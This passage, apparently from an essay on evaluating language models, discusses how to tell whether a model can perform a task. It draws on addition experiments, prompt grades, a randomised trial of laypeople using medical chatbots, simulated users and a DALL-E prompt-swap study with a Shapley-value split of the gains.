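1. Decide what counts as success at φ and generate many questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions.
3. Put every question to the model under each set.
4. Using a test fixed in advance, discard every output that was not an attempt at φ.
5. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining outputs under at least one set of conditions, it is able to φ. If there is no such set, it is not.

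Step 4 separates two things that an ordinary score mixes together:

P(success) = P(try) × P(success | try) + P(not try) × P(success | not try)

The ability concerns P(success | try). The model's point on the "output 57" prompt comes from the last term. If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 54 of the other 60 right, its raw score is 54 per cent, but it succeeds in 90 per cent of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin use the same split to explain two common techniques. Few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples before the question, helps partly by getting the model to try the intended task. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks for reasoning before the answer, makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Jo's instruction for the car wash question may have done both, because it made the model reason and write down which task it was doing.

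Discarding outputs leaves fewer questions on which to judge a model. If it attempts only 20 questions in 1,000 and gets 19 right, its success rate is 95 per cent, but those 20 may be the easiest. Harding and Sharadin warn against claiming an ability based on such a narrow range.

### The same sums under three prompts

The table below applies the test to a plain question, the "output 57" prompt and a prompt that teaches column addition. The entries are the replies of an imaginary model that follows each prompt without mistakes.

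| Question | Plain question | "Output 57" | Column addition taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 + 34 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| 24 + 34 (relevant change) | 58 | 57 | 58 |
| 27 + 34 (relevant change) | 61 | 57 | 61 |
| The sum of 23 and 34 (irrelevant change) | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Was the first reply an attempt to add? | Yes | No | Yes |

The second prompt fails the first part of the test because the reply stays at 57 when the numbers being added change. The request for a random number fails the second part because the reply will usually change when the user writes "plus" instead of "+". A better explanation of the "output 57" reply is that the model is repeating a number from its prompt. Harding and Sharadin test that explanation in the same way. The reply should change if the user replaces 57 with another number, but not if the user replaces "output" with "say".

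The tester must change the question in a way that changes the right answer. If 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 33, a model that adds perfectly will still reply 57. The tester must also leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the prompter fills in the correct answer to each new question, a model that copies it will give the same replies as a model that adds.

A more thorough cheat would pass, such as a prompt containing a table of all 8,100 sums of two-digit numbers. The model's reply would change from 57 to 58 when 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 34, and stay the same when the question is reworded, although the model has only looked it up. Harding and Sharadin can answer that a tester should look for changes that separate the rival explanations, such as falsifying one entry in the table or asking for 123 + 34. But this only works if the tester already suspects a table. The same difficulty arises when a model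 has memorised the answers in training.

Some experimenters deliberately put an answer in the prompt. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the researchers began multiple-choice prompts with "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by a randomly chosen option that the model had not picked without the hint. They then studied the cases in which the model switched to that option. Because the questions had not changed, the hint explains the new answers better than any reasoning about the questions does.

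The test also exposes a gap in the car wash experiment. Jo kept the question fixed, so driving was the right answer in every run. A prompt that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommend driving to everyone, even someone going to the car wash to pay a bill, would have produced the same counts. The model's written task statements are evidence against this, but a relevant change to the question, one that made walking the right answer, would have tested it directly.

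### A method without an answer

The prompt that teaches column addition passes the test. In an early experiment with such a prompt, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, gave Codex, an OpenAI model of that time, three worked additions with answers of at most five digits. Each example spelled out every step, including how to derive each carry. Codex then added almost perfectly up to answers of 19 digits, where it began to reach its context limit. When the prompt contained only solved sums, or only instructions in words, accuracy fell as the numbers grew.

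Every question came with the same three examples, so the prompt could not have contained the answers, but it did contain the method. Zhou and colleagues checked whether Codex was using that method. Whenever the final answer was right, so were all the intermediate steps. When the researchers put an error into every calculation step of the examples, accuracy dropped to almost zero.

This second check resembles replacing 57 with another number. The replies followed the taught procedure even when it no longer gave the sum. It seems too strict to conclude that Codex was never trying to add and was only carrying out written steps, because carrying out correct column addition, unlike copying 57, is a way of adding, as it is for a child who has just learned it at school. Similarly, Harding and Sharadin hold that someone whose rule of thumb gives the right verdict on every vase can detect forgeries.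 So Codex could add with a method that someone else supplied, but its success with the lesson does not show that it would have found or chosen the method without help.

A model can also succeed without using the method in its prompt. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave models a rule that adds the last digits of two numbers, records the result, removes those digits and starts again, and asked for every intermediate state as well as the sum. With five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, got 90 of 100 sums right, but its written states were correct in only 24 of those 90. In the other 66, it must have reached the sum another way or recorded its steps badly. The supplied rule therefore deserves much less credit than it does with Codex, although both prompts taught a method and both models usually added correctly.

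Carrying out a known method can be hard in itself. Barman and colleagues also had Qwen3-32B write a general formula for a school word problem and apply it to a similar problem with new numbers. It wrote the right formula for 191 problems. It then solved 181 of the matching problems when the numbers were ordinary, but only 90 when they were much larger.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the experimenters gave models an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size as without it. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 255 for eight. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) therefore discusses a rival explanation, that the models ran out of space for their answers. On either explanation, the models' difficulty was not in finding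 the method, so giving it to them could not help much.

### Grades of help

"With help" and "without help" are too coarse for these cases. A prompt can supply at least six kinds of thing:

| What the prompt supplies | Example for 23 + 34 | What is left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Format | "Reply with a number only" | Recognising the task, finding a method and carrying it out |
| Task | "Add these two numbers" | Finding a method and carrying it out |
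| Worked examples | "12 + 15 = 27" | Seeing what the examples have in common and applying it |
| Method | The rules of column addition | Carrying out the steps |
| Hint fitted to the item | "The units add up to 7" | Finishing the sum |
| Answer | "Output 57" | Copying |

People who build tutoring and training systems have made similar scales. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes a programming tutor with eight levels of help, from encouragement to a complete solution. There, walking through a worked example gives away more than describing the approach in words. In the table above, the examples come first because a bare "12 + 15 = 27" shows no steps. The Codex prompt contained examples with every step written out, so it also belongs under "method". The order of the middle grades depends on how much detail a prompter includes.

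Evaluators could also check the grade of a prompt against written rules. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) has such rules for hints used in training. A hint that names a strategy must name at least one method that a student could look up, and it must not contain a sequence of steps, the answer or a number from the problem. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) divides hints fitted to the item into five levels, from feedback on a failed attempt to a paraphrase of the whole solution.

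The biggest difference is between the fourth grade and the fifth. A prompter can write a format, a task description, some examples and a method once and use them for every question. But to write a fitted hint, she has to look at the particular question and may have to solve part of it. Jo's four-step instruction was a general method, and the leading follow-up question was a fitted hint.

An evaluator can report more than one grade. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, defines three scores for each task. The model attempts the task with no help, then with the correct results of the earlier steps it depends on, and then with false ones. The gap between the first two scores measures how much the help adds, and the third shows how far false help misleads the model. Zhou and colleagues' results fit the same scheme, except that the help was a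 method rather than earlier results. Accuracy fell on long sums without the detailed lesson, was nearly perfect with it, and was almost zero when the lesson was wrong throughout.

### Rival explanations of a correct sum

Harding and Sharadin concede that behaviour never fully settles which explanation is best. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known example, which Barman and colleagues apply to language models. Kripke defined a function called "quus":

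x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Every number the questioner adds in the table of three prompts is below 57, so a model that computed quus would give the same replies as one that adds. Asking about larger numbers would reveal the difference, but another function could differ from addition only for still larger numbers, and no finite list of questions rules out every such function.

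An evaluator can reasonably set quus aside as a philosopher's far-fetched invention, but other rivals to addition are harder to dismiss. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), language models that write a sum from left to right look only one column ahead to decide whether to carry. This shortcut gives the right answer to every question in the table, but it is unreliable on sums such as 147 + 255 = 402. The first digit depends on whether the tens column carries. The tens digits, 4 and 5, add up to 9, so that column carries only if the units column does. A model that looks only one column ahead doesn't check the units, so it has to guess whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

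Bayes' rule explains why some tests tell us more than others. For two explanations of an output:

new odds = old odds × P(output | first explanation) ÷ P(output | second explanation)

When the prompt says to output 57 and the question is 23 + 34, adding and copying both predict 57, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the answer doesn't change the odds between them. If the question changes to 24 + 34 and the instruction stays the same, adding predicts 58 and copying still predicts 57. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* argues that behaviour often fails to separate the explanations for language models because researchers know so little in advance about what strategies a model might have learned, whereas for human subjects they can draw on decades of psychology and neuroscience. Evidence from inside the model can help where behaviour cannot, and Harding and Sharadin agree that evaluators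 may sometimes need it.

They also concede that some tasks allow no irrelevant changes. In translation, almost any change to a sentence may alter its correct translation. An evaluator could still reword the request to translate, but that would show only that the model understands both wordings.

The second part of the test can also overrate an erratic model. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites earlier work in which models that were good at ordinary sums did badly with unfamiliar symbols or gave different answers to A + B and B + A. If a model answers 57 for one order and 67 for the other, its output has changed when it should not have, so the procedure discards both answers, including the wrong one. But the test cannot distinguish a model that adds erratically from one that is doing something else, and if the model was adding badly, the mistake should count against it.

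### Any prompt at all

The analysis excludes prompts that supply a single answer, but its wording is still "there are background conditions", so one successful set is enough. It does not matter whether a novice, only one specialist in the world, or nobody would write the prompt. Harding and Sharadin accept this for claims about the model in general, and they recommend finding the best conditions for each model separately when comparing several.

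*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability differently, by average performance over a range of questions and prompts, and requires that small changes in wording make little difference. Suppose that a model succeeds in 95 per cent of attempts with one of 100 equally likely prompts and never succeeds with the other 99. The model has the ability by Harding and Sharadin's analysis, but its average success rate is only 0.95 per cent. An evaluator who uses an average has to specify a set of prompts and a weight for each, and so has to decide whose prompts to include.

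Harding and Sharadin offer a narrower kind of claim for a product on sale. The evaluator holds fixed whatever the developer controls and varies only what users can change, usually the prompt. The evaluator also considers only inputs that the model could receive in use. This rules out some exotic set-ups, but it doesn't separate a beginner's prompts from an expert's, because both can type into the same box.

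A model that training has made unable even to try to write hate speech raises the same problem for the if-clause as Lehrer's man with the red sweets. Harding and Sharadin suggest borrowing Mandelkern and colleagues' idea of a practically available action. They would measure an action's availability to a language model by the probability that the model produces a text that counts as doing it. But that probability depends on the input, and therefore on the prompter. Recommending the drive to the car wash was almost unavailable to Claude Sonnet 4.5 after the bare question and readily available after Jo's instruction.

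Bie and colleagues think a model should need much less help from its prompter. They tried several other wordings of their addition question, found none that helped significantly, and argue that the form of a prompt should not matter to an intelligent system as long as the intent is clear. By that standard, a model that needs a lesson in column addition has a weakness even if it adds well afterwards, though under the conditional analysis its sums after the lesson are enough to show that it can add.

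## Members of the public who asked a chatbot for medical advice

The testers in the addition experiments knew what they wanted from a model and how to ask for it. A person with stomach pain may not know which of her symptoms matter, and she can easily leave out the one a model needs to reach the right answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how well ordinary people do with a chatbot's help, run with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024.

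The team, led from the University of Oxford, asked each participant to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten written cases. Three doctors wrote the cases, which included gallstones, pneumonia and a bleed around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case. The cases also included irrelevant details of the patient's life and medical history.

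Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Their answer about conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list. Three groups had to consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the internet before it replies. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

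The researchers also gave each model the full text of every case and put the same two questions to it directly.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the full case names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names a relevant condition in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
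| Model with the full case picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot were better at naming conditions. Their odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 1.76 times those of chatbot users, so they were right at most about 48 per cent of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a level of care. Overall, 43 per cent of those choices were right, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing.

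The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between models and users in naming conditions. Listing more conditions gave more chances of a match, and participants listed only 1.33 on average. The question about the level of care allowed only one answer, so it gives a fairer comparison. The gap there was much smaller, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant. Users were not the only source of error, since the three models together chose the wrong level of care in 44 per cent of runs even when given all the facts.

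### Where the right answers got lost

A user could fail because the model never mentioned a relevant condition, or because the user did not take it up:

P(user right) = P(mentioned) × P(user right | mentioned) + P(not mentioned) × P(user right | not mentioned)

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 68.6 per cent of conversations on average, compared with 94.9 per cent when they had the full case. Users took up at most about half (0.345 ÷ 0.686) of the relevant conditions the models mentioned, even if every relevant condition they named came from the model.

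Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. A participant with the gallstones case never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

In one example from Bean and colleagues, two users described the brain bleed to GPT-4o in very similar words. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one wrote that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that user to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, but sudden onset is medically relevant, and Harding and Sharadin's test requires the output to change when something relevant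 changes. GPT-4o's advice to the other user was still bad, because the symptoms that user described also fit meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for the same case.

Some mistakes had little to do with the user. In two of the 30 conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the user gave more detail. Another model told someone in Britain to call an incomplete American phone number and then the Australian emergency line.

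Users also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were right. Of the conditions users finally listed, 38.7 per cent were right, which is hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random. One user explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed laypeople and found that they similarly let the technology gather and analyse information but put it together and made the final decision themselves.

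Only failures of the prompt are evidence about which options were available to the model. If a chatbot correctly mentions gallstones but the user writes down indigestion, the user's prompt worked. The wrong answer is then evidence against the claim that a user can assess the case with the model, but not against the claim that the model can name the condition. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a reply that mixes one right suggestion with two wrong ones is only partly a good answer.

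Better prompts alone would have brought the chatbot groups roughly level with the control group at best. If every user's prompt had worked as well as the full case did, but users had made no better use of the replies, they would have been right in at most 0.949 × 0.503 ≈ 48 per cent of cases. If they had kept their own prompts but taken up every relevant condition in the replies, they would have reached about 69 per cent.

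### The same questions with and without users

Even when the models in the Oxford trial were tested without users, they had expert prompters, because their prompts contained the doctors' carefully revised cases. Patients at home have no such text to paste in. Examination scores have the same weakness. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical licensing questions about the same conditions, taken from the MedQA collection. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent where its users scored below 20.

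*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) made a similar comparison outside medicine, using 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used test of language models. Paid participants answered some of the questions unaided and others with GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Each model also answered each question 50 times without a user.

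Part of the apparent gap between models and their users came from the testers' choice of prompt. When the testers allowed the model to reply only with a letter, as many published tests do, its accuracy differed from that of people using it by an average of 21 percentage points. When they let it reply freely, the difference fell to 10 points.

Unlike in the medical trial, the chatbots usually helped. When participants answered a question alone before using a model, 54 per cent of wrong answers became right and only 10 per cent of right answers became wrong. In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people without it, but worse than GPT-4o alone. Averaged over subjects, GPT-4o beat Llama-3.1-8b by 25 points when the models worked alone, but by only five to nine points when people used them.

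Chang and colleagues then looked at questions that a model had answered correctly in all 50 trials but that a user of the same model got wrong. Across more than 300 such conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer in 36 per cent, a wrong one in 21 per cent and no clear answer in 43 per cent. The model therefore usually failed to give the right answer in the conversation, most likely because of the prompt. In 69 per cent of the conversations, the user's first real message did not closely copy the question. Often the user had asked a related question that left out something essential.

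In the medical trial, a larger share of the failures probably came from people not using a good answer the model had given them. GPT-4o had mentioned a relevant condition in at least 47 per cent of the conversations that ended in a wrong answer. People can recognise the answer to a school mathematics question more easily than they can tell which of several diagnoses is right.

Models sometimes did better with users than in tests without them, so a score from such tests is not an upper limit on what a model can do with users. The researchers collected conversations that ended in a right answer although the model had been right in fewer than 10 per cent of its 50 trials without a user. GPT-4o itself had supplied the answer in 49 per cent of these conversations and Llama-3.1-8b in 43 per cent. Some of this must be luck, since the researchers selected conversations that had ended well. But in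 about one conversation in ten, the model moved from a wrong or unclear answer to a right one as the user continued.

### Programs in place of patients

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so many evaluators have a second language model play the user. If the simulated user wrote what ordinary people write, evaluators could measure how well the model being tested helps the public without recruiting anyone.

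Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o as the patient. They told it that it had no medical knowledge and should describe its symptoms in plain language. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of conversations, compared with less than 34.5 per cent for real users. They chose the right level of care in 57.3 per cent of conversations.

The simulated patients also failed to show which cases people would find hard. If they had been better than real users by the same amount in every case, an evaluator could have corrected for the difference. But when they chose the right level of care 10 percentage points more often in one case than in another, real users did so only two to three points more often. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to real users' success. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and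 case, all ten chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly.

A likely reason is that telling GPT-4o to have no medical knowledge does not remove that knowledge. It can still mention that a headache came on suddenly because a doctor would want that detail. In terms of the example of Lizzie and her buttons, the simulated user has more information about which option works than the person it stands in for.

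Other researchers have found simulated users unreliable on other tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on a standard test of customer-service agents. It finds the simulators too cooperative, too uniform and too rarely frustrated or vague, so agents succeed more often with them than with real people. For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for shopping tasks from the same test. Tests with simulated users overestimated the agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. The simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so an evaluator who relies on them may misjudge how well a model works for those groups.

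Chang and colleagues improved the simulator by training GPT-4o on real conversations about 237 of their questions, then tested it on the other 159. Across these held-out questions, training raised the correlation between the success rates of simulated and real users from 0.41 to 0.63 when the users consulted GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 when they consulted Llama-3.1-8b. But for Llama-3.1-8b, the model's success rate when given the question without any user already had a correlation of 0.61 with that of real users.

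### Skilled and unskilled users

Members of the public also differ from one another. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) studied about 27,000 conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. They came from WildChat, a collection of chats by people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting their chats be published. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how skilfully each user worked with the chatbot, and several models checked the conversations for signs of failure.

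The most skilled users had failures in 64 per cent of their conversations, compared with 24 per cent for the least skilled. Potts and Sudhof attribute this partly to the skilled users' more complex tasks, which averaged 3.1 on a five-point scale of complexity, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled. When they adjusted for complexity and the length of the conversation, greater skill was associated with more success. The most skilled users refined their goals and questioned the replies as they went along in 93 per cent of their conversations. The least skilled did so in under 1 per cent and mostly accepted the replies they received.

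Passive users also tend not to notice when things go wrong. In the most skilled group, 59 per cent of failures were visible in the conversation, for instance because the user objected, compared with 12 per cent in the least skilled group. This gap is partly a result of the method, because objecting to a bad answer both raises a user's skill rating and makes the failure visible. Potts and Sudhof also did not assign tasks or users at random, so they cannot show how much the same person would gain by learning to prompt better. But highly skilled users were rare in their data throughout the period, so an expert prompter is not representative of users in general.

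### Asking for the missing facts

When a patient gives an incomplete account, a doctor asks where the pain is, when it began and what medicines the patient takes. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1975 study in which the diagnosis doctors reached after reading the referral letter and taking the history agreed with the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. One can therefore object that the models are excused too easily in the Oxford trial. If giving good medical advice includes finding out what is wrong, then dealing with an incomplete message is part of the task, and a model that answers one without asking questions has failed at something a doctor must be able to do.

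In *SymptomAI*, Google researchers Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version was instructed only to stay on medical topics, so the user decided what to mention. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Among people who later reported a doctor's diagnosis, the interviewing versions were on average 27.57 per cent more accurate than the first version, counting a list as correct if the doctor's diagnosis was among its first five entries.

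Two of those versions used the standard questions that medical students learn, and their accuracy was 77.5 per cent. Two others let the model choose its questions and controlled only the number of turns, and their accuracy was 72.1 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant. The model could evidently choose useful questions once it was told to hold an interview. That instruction, like Jo's for the car wash, gave only a general method. It came from the developer, so a patient could benefit without knowing anything about prompting.

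The trial had no group without a chatbot and did not measure what people decided to do afterwards, so it does not show that interviews would have closed the gap that Bean and colleagues found. A registered trial in China comes closer to repeating Bean and colleagues' study. Its 6,360 participants answer a medical question unaided and then again with a search engine or one of two DeepSeek models, according to Veeva's trial listing, *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*. The listing gives no results.

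*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found in four small studies that people valued a chatbot's questions, even when they delayed the answer by several turns. In a blinded comparison, participants rated a chatbot that sought context as more helpful than one that did not.

Newer models still often give advice before gathering information. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases that opened with short, misspelt messages such as "leg sore maybe pulled it." In nine of the 12 combinations of model and case, the first reply gave self-care advice. When the researchers added a short instruction to establish the important facts first, none of the 12 first replies did so.

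The instruction was less successful at getting the models to ask the right question. In one case, a vomiting patient suspected food poisoning and only later mentioned that he took insulin for diabetes and had skipped a dose, which is potentially dangerous while vomiting. None of the three models asked about chronic illness or medicines in its first reply without the instruction, and only one did with it. Hua and colleagues ran each combination once and wrote the cases to expose this weakness, so their counts are weak evidence of how common it is in ordinary use.

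Tests suggest that interviewing patients is a separate skill from diagnosing them. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 15 models fell by 13 to 39 percentage points when they had to draw out the facts of a case over several turns. With more turns, their questions became more relevant, but their diagnostic accuracy levelled off. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated psychiatric clinic, the best models scored higher than human experts on diagnostic rigour (3.14 to 2.54) but lower on interview professionalism (3.72 to 4.25).

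### How the three views divide the result

On the pair view, success depends on the users' final answers, and the pairs in the Oxford trial did badly. They were worse at naming conditions than the models given the full case, and worse than people with a search engine. This is surprising if a pair pools its members' abilities, as in Naumov and Tao's logic, where a larger group always knows how to do what its members know how to do. But people who received a chatbot relied on search engines less than the control group did, so they largely gave up a method that might have worked better. So a pair can fail because one member stops using a method they had before.

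On the relative view, each model has several figures, including one for the doctors' text and another for the public's messages. A clinic where nurses enter complete notes might reasonably use the first. A company that offers a symptom checker to everyone should use the second. The narrower kind of claim that Harding and Sharadin recommend for products would also suit that company, with real members of the public as the users.

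Defenders of the model view can point out that the doctors' text described symptoms without naming a diagnosis and included irrelevant details that the models had to ignore. That is a good reason to credit the models with the ability to name a relevant condition when they have the facts, but not with the ability to give good medical advice, which also requires choosing the right level of care and noticing what the patient has left out.

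For this wider ability, the user's poor prompt is a weaker excuse than it was for the car wash question, because a model in a conversation can ask for a better one, just as an expert on Ming vases who cannot see a vase properly will ask for better light. Asking will not always work, since some patients do not know the answer and one participant in the Oxford trial withheld information on purpose to test the model. But in the headache case, GPT-4o could have asked whether the pain came on suddenly, and the participant had the answer in the text in front of him.

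## An image experiment that swapped prompts between models

When people switch to a newer model, they often change their prompts too, so a better result may come from the model, the prompts or both. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects by taking prompts that people had written for one text-to-image model and running them on another. The study first circulated in 2024 as *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts*, and the journal version adds a second experiment.

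### Ten attempts at a picture

In December 2023, the researchers recruited 2,059 people online and gave each person one of 15 target images, which included architectural photographs and graphic designs. Each participant had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts and get as close to the target as possible. Participants could look back at their earlier prompts and pictures, but the model treated every prompt as new. Each participant earned $4, plus $8 if their best picture was among the top 20 per cent. After the researchers removed people who did not finish or who kept repeating a prompt, 1,893 participants and 18,560 prompts remained.

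The researchers assigned participants at random to one of three systems without telling them which. One group used DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022, and another used its 2023 successor, DALL-E 3. A third group also used DALL-E 3, but GPT-4 rewrote their prompts first.

To score the pictures, the researchers used CLIP, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. With *t* for the target's list and *g* for the generated picture's list, the score is:

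similarity = (t · g) ÷ (|t| × |g|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two lists of numbers, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. Because the same prompt produces a different picture each time, the researchers made ten pictures for each prompt and averaged the scores. They got consistent results with DreamSim, a measure that follows human judgements of similarity more closely.

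On average, people using DALL-E 3 without the rewriting scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24 per cent longer, although nobody had told them to write more. Nouns and adjectives made up about half of the words in both groups' prompts, so the extra words were probably not padding.

### The swap

Several weeks later, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts on DALL-E 3 and the DALL-E 3 group's prompts on DALL-E 2. They also reran each group's prompts on its own model, in case the models had changed. The table shows how much higher each combination scored than DALL-E 2 did with its own group's prompts.

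| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

The newer model improved results from the old prompts by 0.0084, or 51 per cent of the total gain. Jahani and colleagues credit another 0.0079, or 48 per cent, to the changes people made to their prompts. (They estimated each effect separately, so the parts don't add up exactly.) The second estimate's p-value of 0.024 implies a 95 per cent interval from roughly 0.001 to 0.015, so the true share from prompt changes could be anywhere from less than a tenth to nearly nine tenths of the average gain.

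The prompts written for DALL-E 3 made no clear difference on DALL-E 2. DALL-E 3 seems to resemble Smith, who could use the advice about the heavy darts, while DALL-E 2 seems to resemble Susie, who couldn't. This is plausible but not certain, because a clear effect on only one model does not prove that the effects on the two models differ.

The upgrade helped most at low scores, with the estimated gain falling from about 0.022 at the bottom of the range to about 0.011 at the top. The gain due to prompts showed no clear trend across the range, so there is no sign that only a few expert prompters benefited from rewording.

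The second experiment, in the summer of 2025, used the same design for a more open-ended task. The researchers asked 1,857 people to create a logo from a short brief, such as one for a family brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI language model, then compared the logos in nearly 21 million pairs, and the researchers calculated each logo's quality score from its wins and losses. People with DALL-E 3 again wrote prompts about 25 per cent longer. This time the change of model accounted for 93 per cent of the improvement and the prompts for 7 per cent, a share not statistically distinguishable from zero.

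Jahani and colleagues explain the contrast by arguing that precise instructions matter more when a task has a fixed target than when many different results would be acceptable. Another possible reason is that the brief was already in words, so participants could pass much of it straight to the model, whereas they had to describe a target image first. The scoring may also have missed some of what the longer prompts achieved. People who judged about 19,000 pairs of logos for the researchers often disagreed with one another, so there was no stable human standard for checking GPT-4.1 nano.

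### Automatic rewriting

In the image task, participants whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote scored only 0.0069 higher than the DALL-E 2 group. The rewriting cancelled 58 per cent of the newer model's benefit (1 − 0.0069 ÷ 0.0164). GPT-4 often added details or changed the wording in ways that moved the image further from the target. It received the participant's prompt but not the target image, so it could not tell which details were right.

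In the logo task, the same kind of rewriting made no significant difference. Many added details would fit a request for a brewery logo, so a rewriter given only the request is less likely to make the result worse.

The rewriting also makes it harder to say what DALL-E 3 can do. By default, OpenAI's interface for programmers sent each prompt through GPT-4, so the image model received its prompt from another model rather than directly from the user. Prompts in the comparison group also went through GPT-4. The researchers could only add a hidden instruction telling it to leave the prompt alone, and it still made some changes. The same typed prompt could therefore support different claims about the image model and about OpenAI's product.

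### Dividing a gain of 25 points

The shares of 51 and 48 per cent depend on the order in which one imagines the changes being made. Invented scores out of 100 make this easier to see:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompts | 50 | 60 |
| New prompts | 52 | 75 |

Changing both raises the score from 50 to 75, a gain of 25 points. There are two ways to get there:

- **Model first:** the new model adds 60 − 50 = 10 points, and the new prompts then add 75 − 60 = 15.
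- **Prompts first:** the new prompts add 52 − 50 = 2 points, and the new model then adds 75 − 52 = 23.

The model therefore gets credit for 10 points or 23, depending on the order. Averaging the two gives it 16.5 points and leaves 8.5 for the prompts. This average is the Shapley value, which economists use to divide the proceeds of a joint project. Treating the two contributors evenly is a rule for sharing credit, so the average doesn't show how much each contributed.

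The order matters because part of the gain appears only when both things change. Statisticians call this part the interaction:

interaction = 75 − 60 − 52 + 50 = 13

total gain = 10 (model alone) + 2 (prompts alone) + 13 (interaction) = 25

Changing the model first credits all 13 points to the prompts, changing the prompts first credits them to the model, and averaging the two orders gives half to each. The split is the same in either order only when the interaction is zero, so that the two contributions add. If the new model had scored 62 with the new prompts, the model would have contributed 10 points and the prompts 2, whichever changed first.

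The same calculation divides the image experiment's total gain of 0.0164 into 0.0084 from changing the model alone, 0.0020 from changing the prompts alone, and a further 0.0060 from changing both together. Jahani and colleagues changed the model first. If the prompts were changed first, the model's share of the gain would be about 88 per cent and the prompts' share 12. Averaging the two orders gives about 70 and 30. The order hardly matters for the logos, where the model's share is 93 per cent in one order and slightly over 100 in the other.

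Measuring the model's effect before the prompts' effect makes sense in some cases. A company that upgrades its model will at first still have its old prompts, and it may want to know how much more it could gain by revising them. The study's order measures that gain. It does not establish more generally that people's prompts supplied half of DALL-E 3's advantage, and the researchers acknowledge that the two effects may interact.

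An interaction can also be negative. Suppose that either the new model or the new prompts alone would raise a score from 50 to 90, and both together would raise it to 95. Whichever comes first then gets 40 of the 45 points. The theory in the study allows for both kinds of interaction:

quality = 1 − e^(−θsx)

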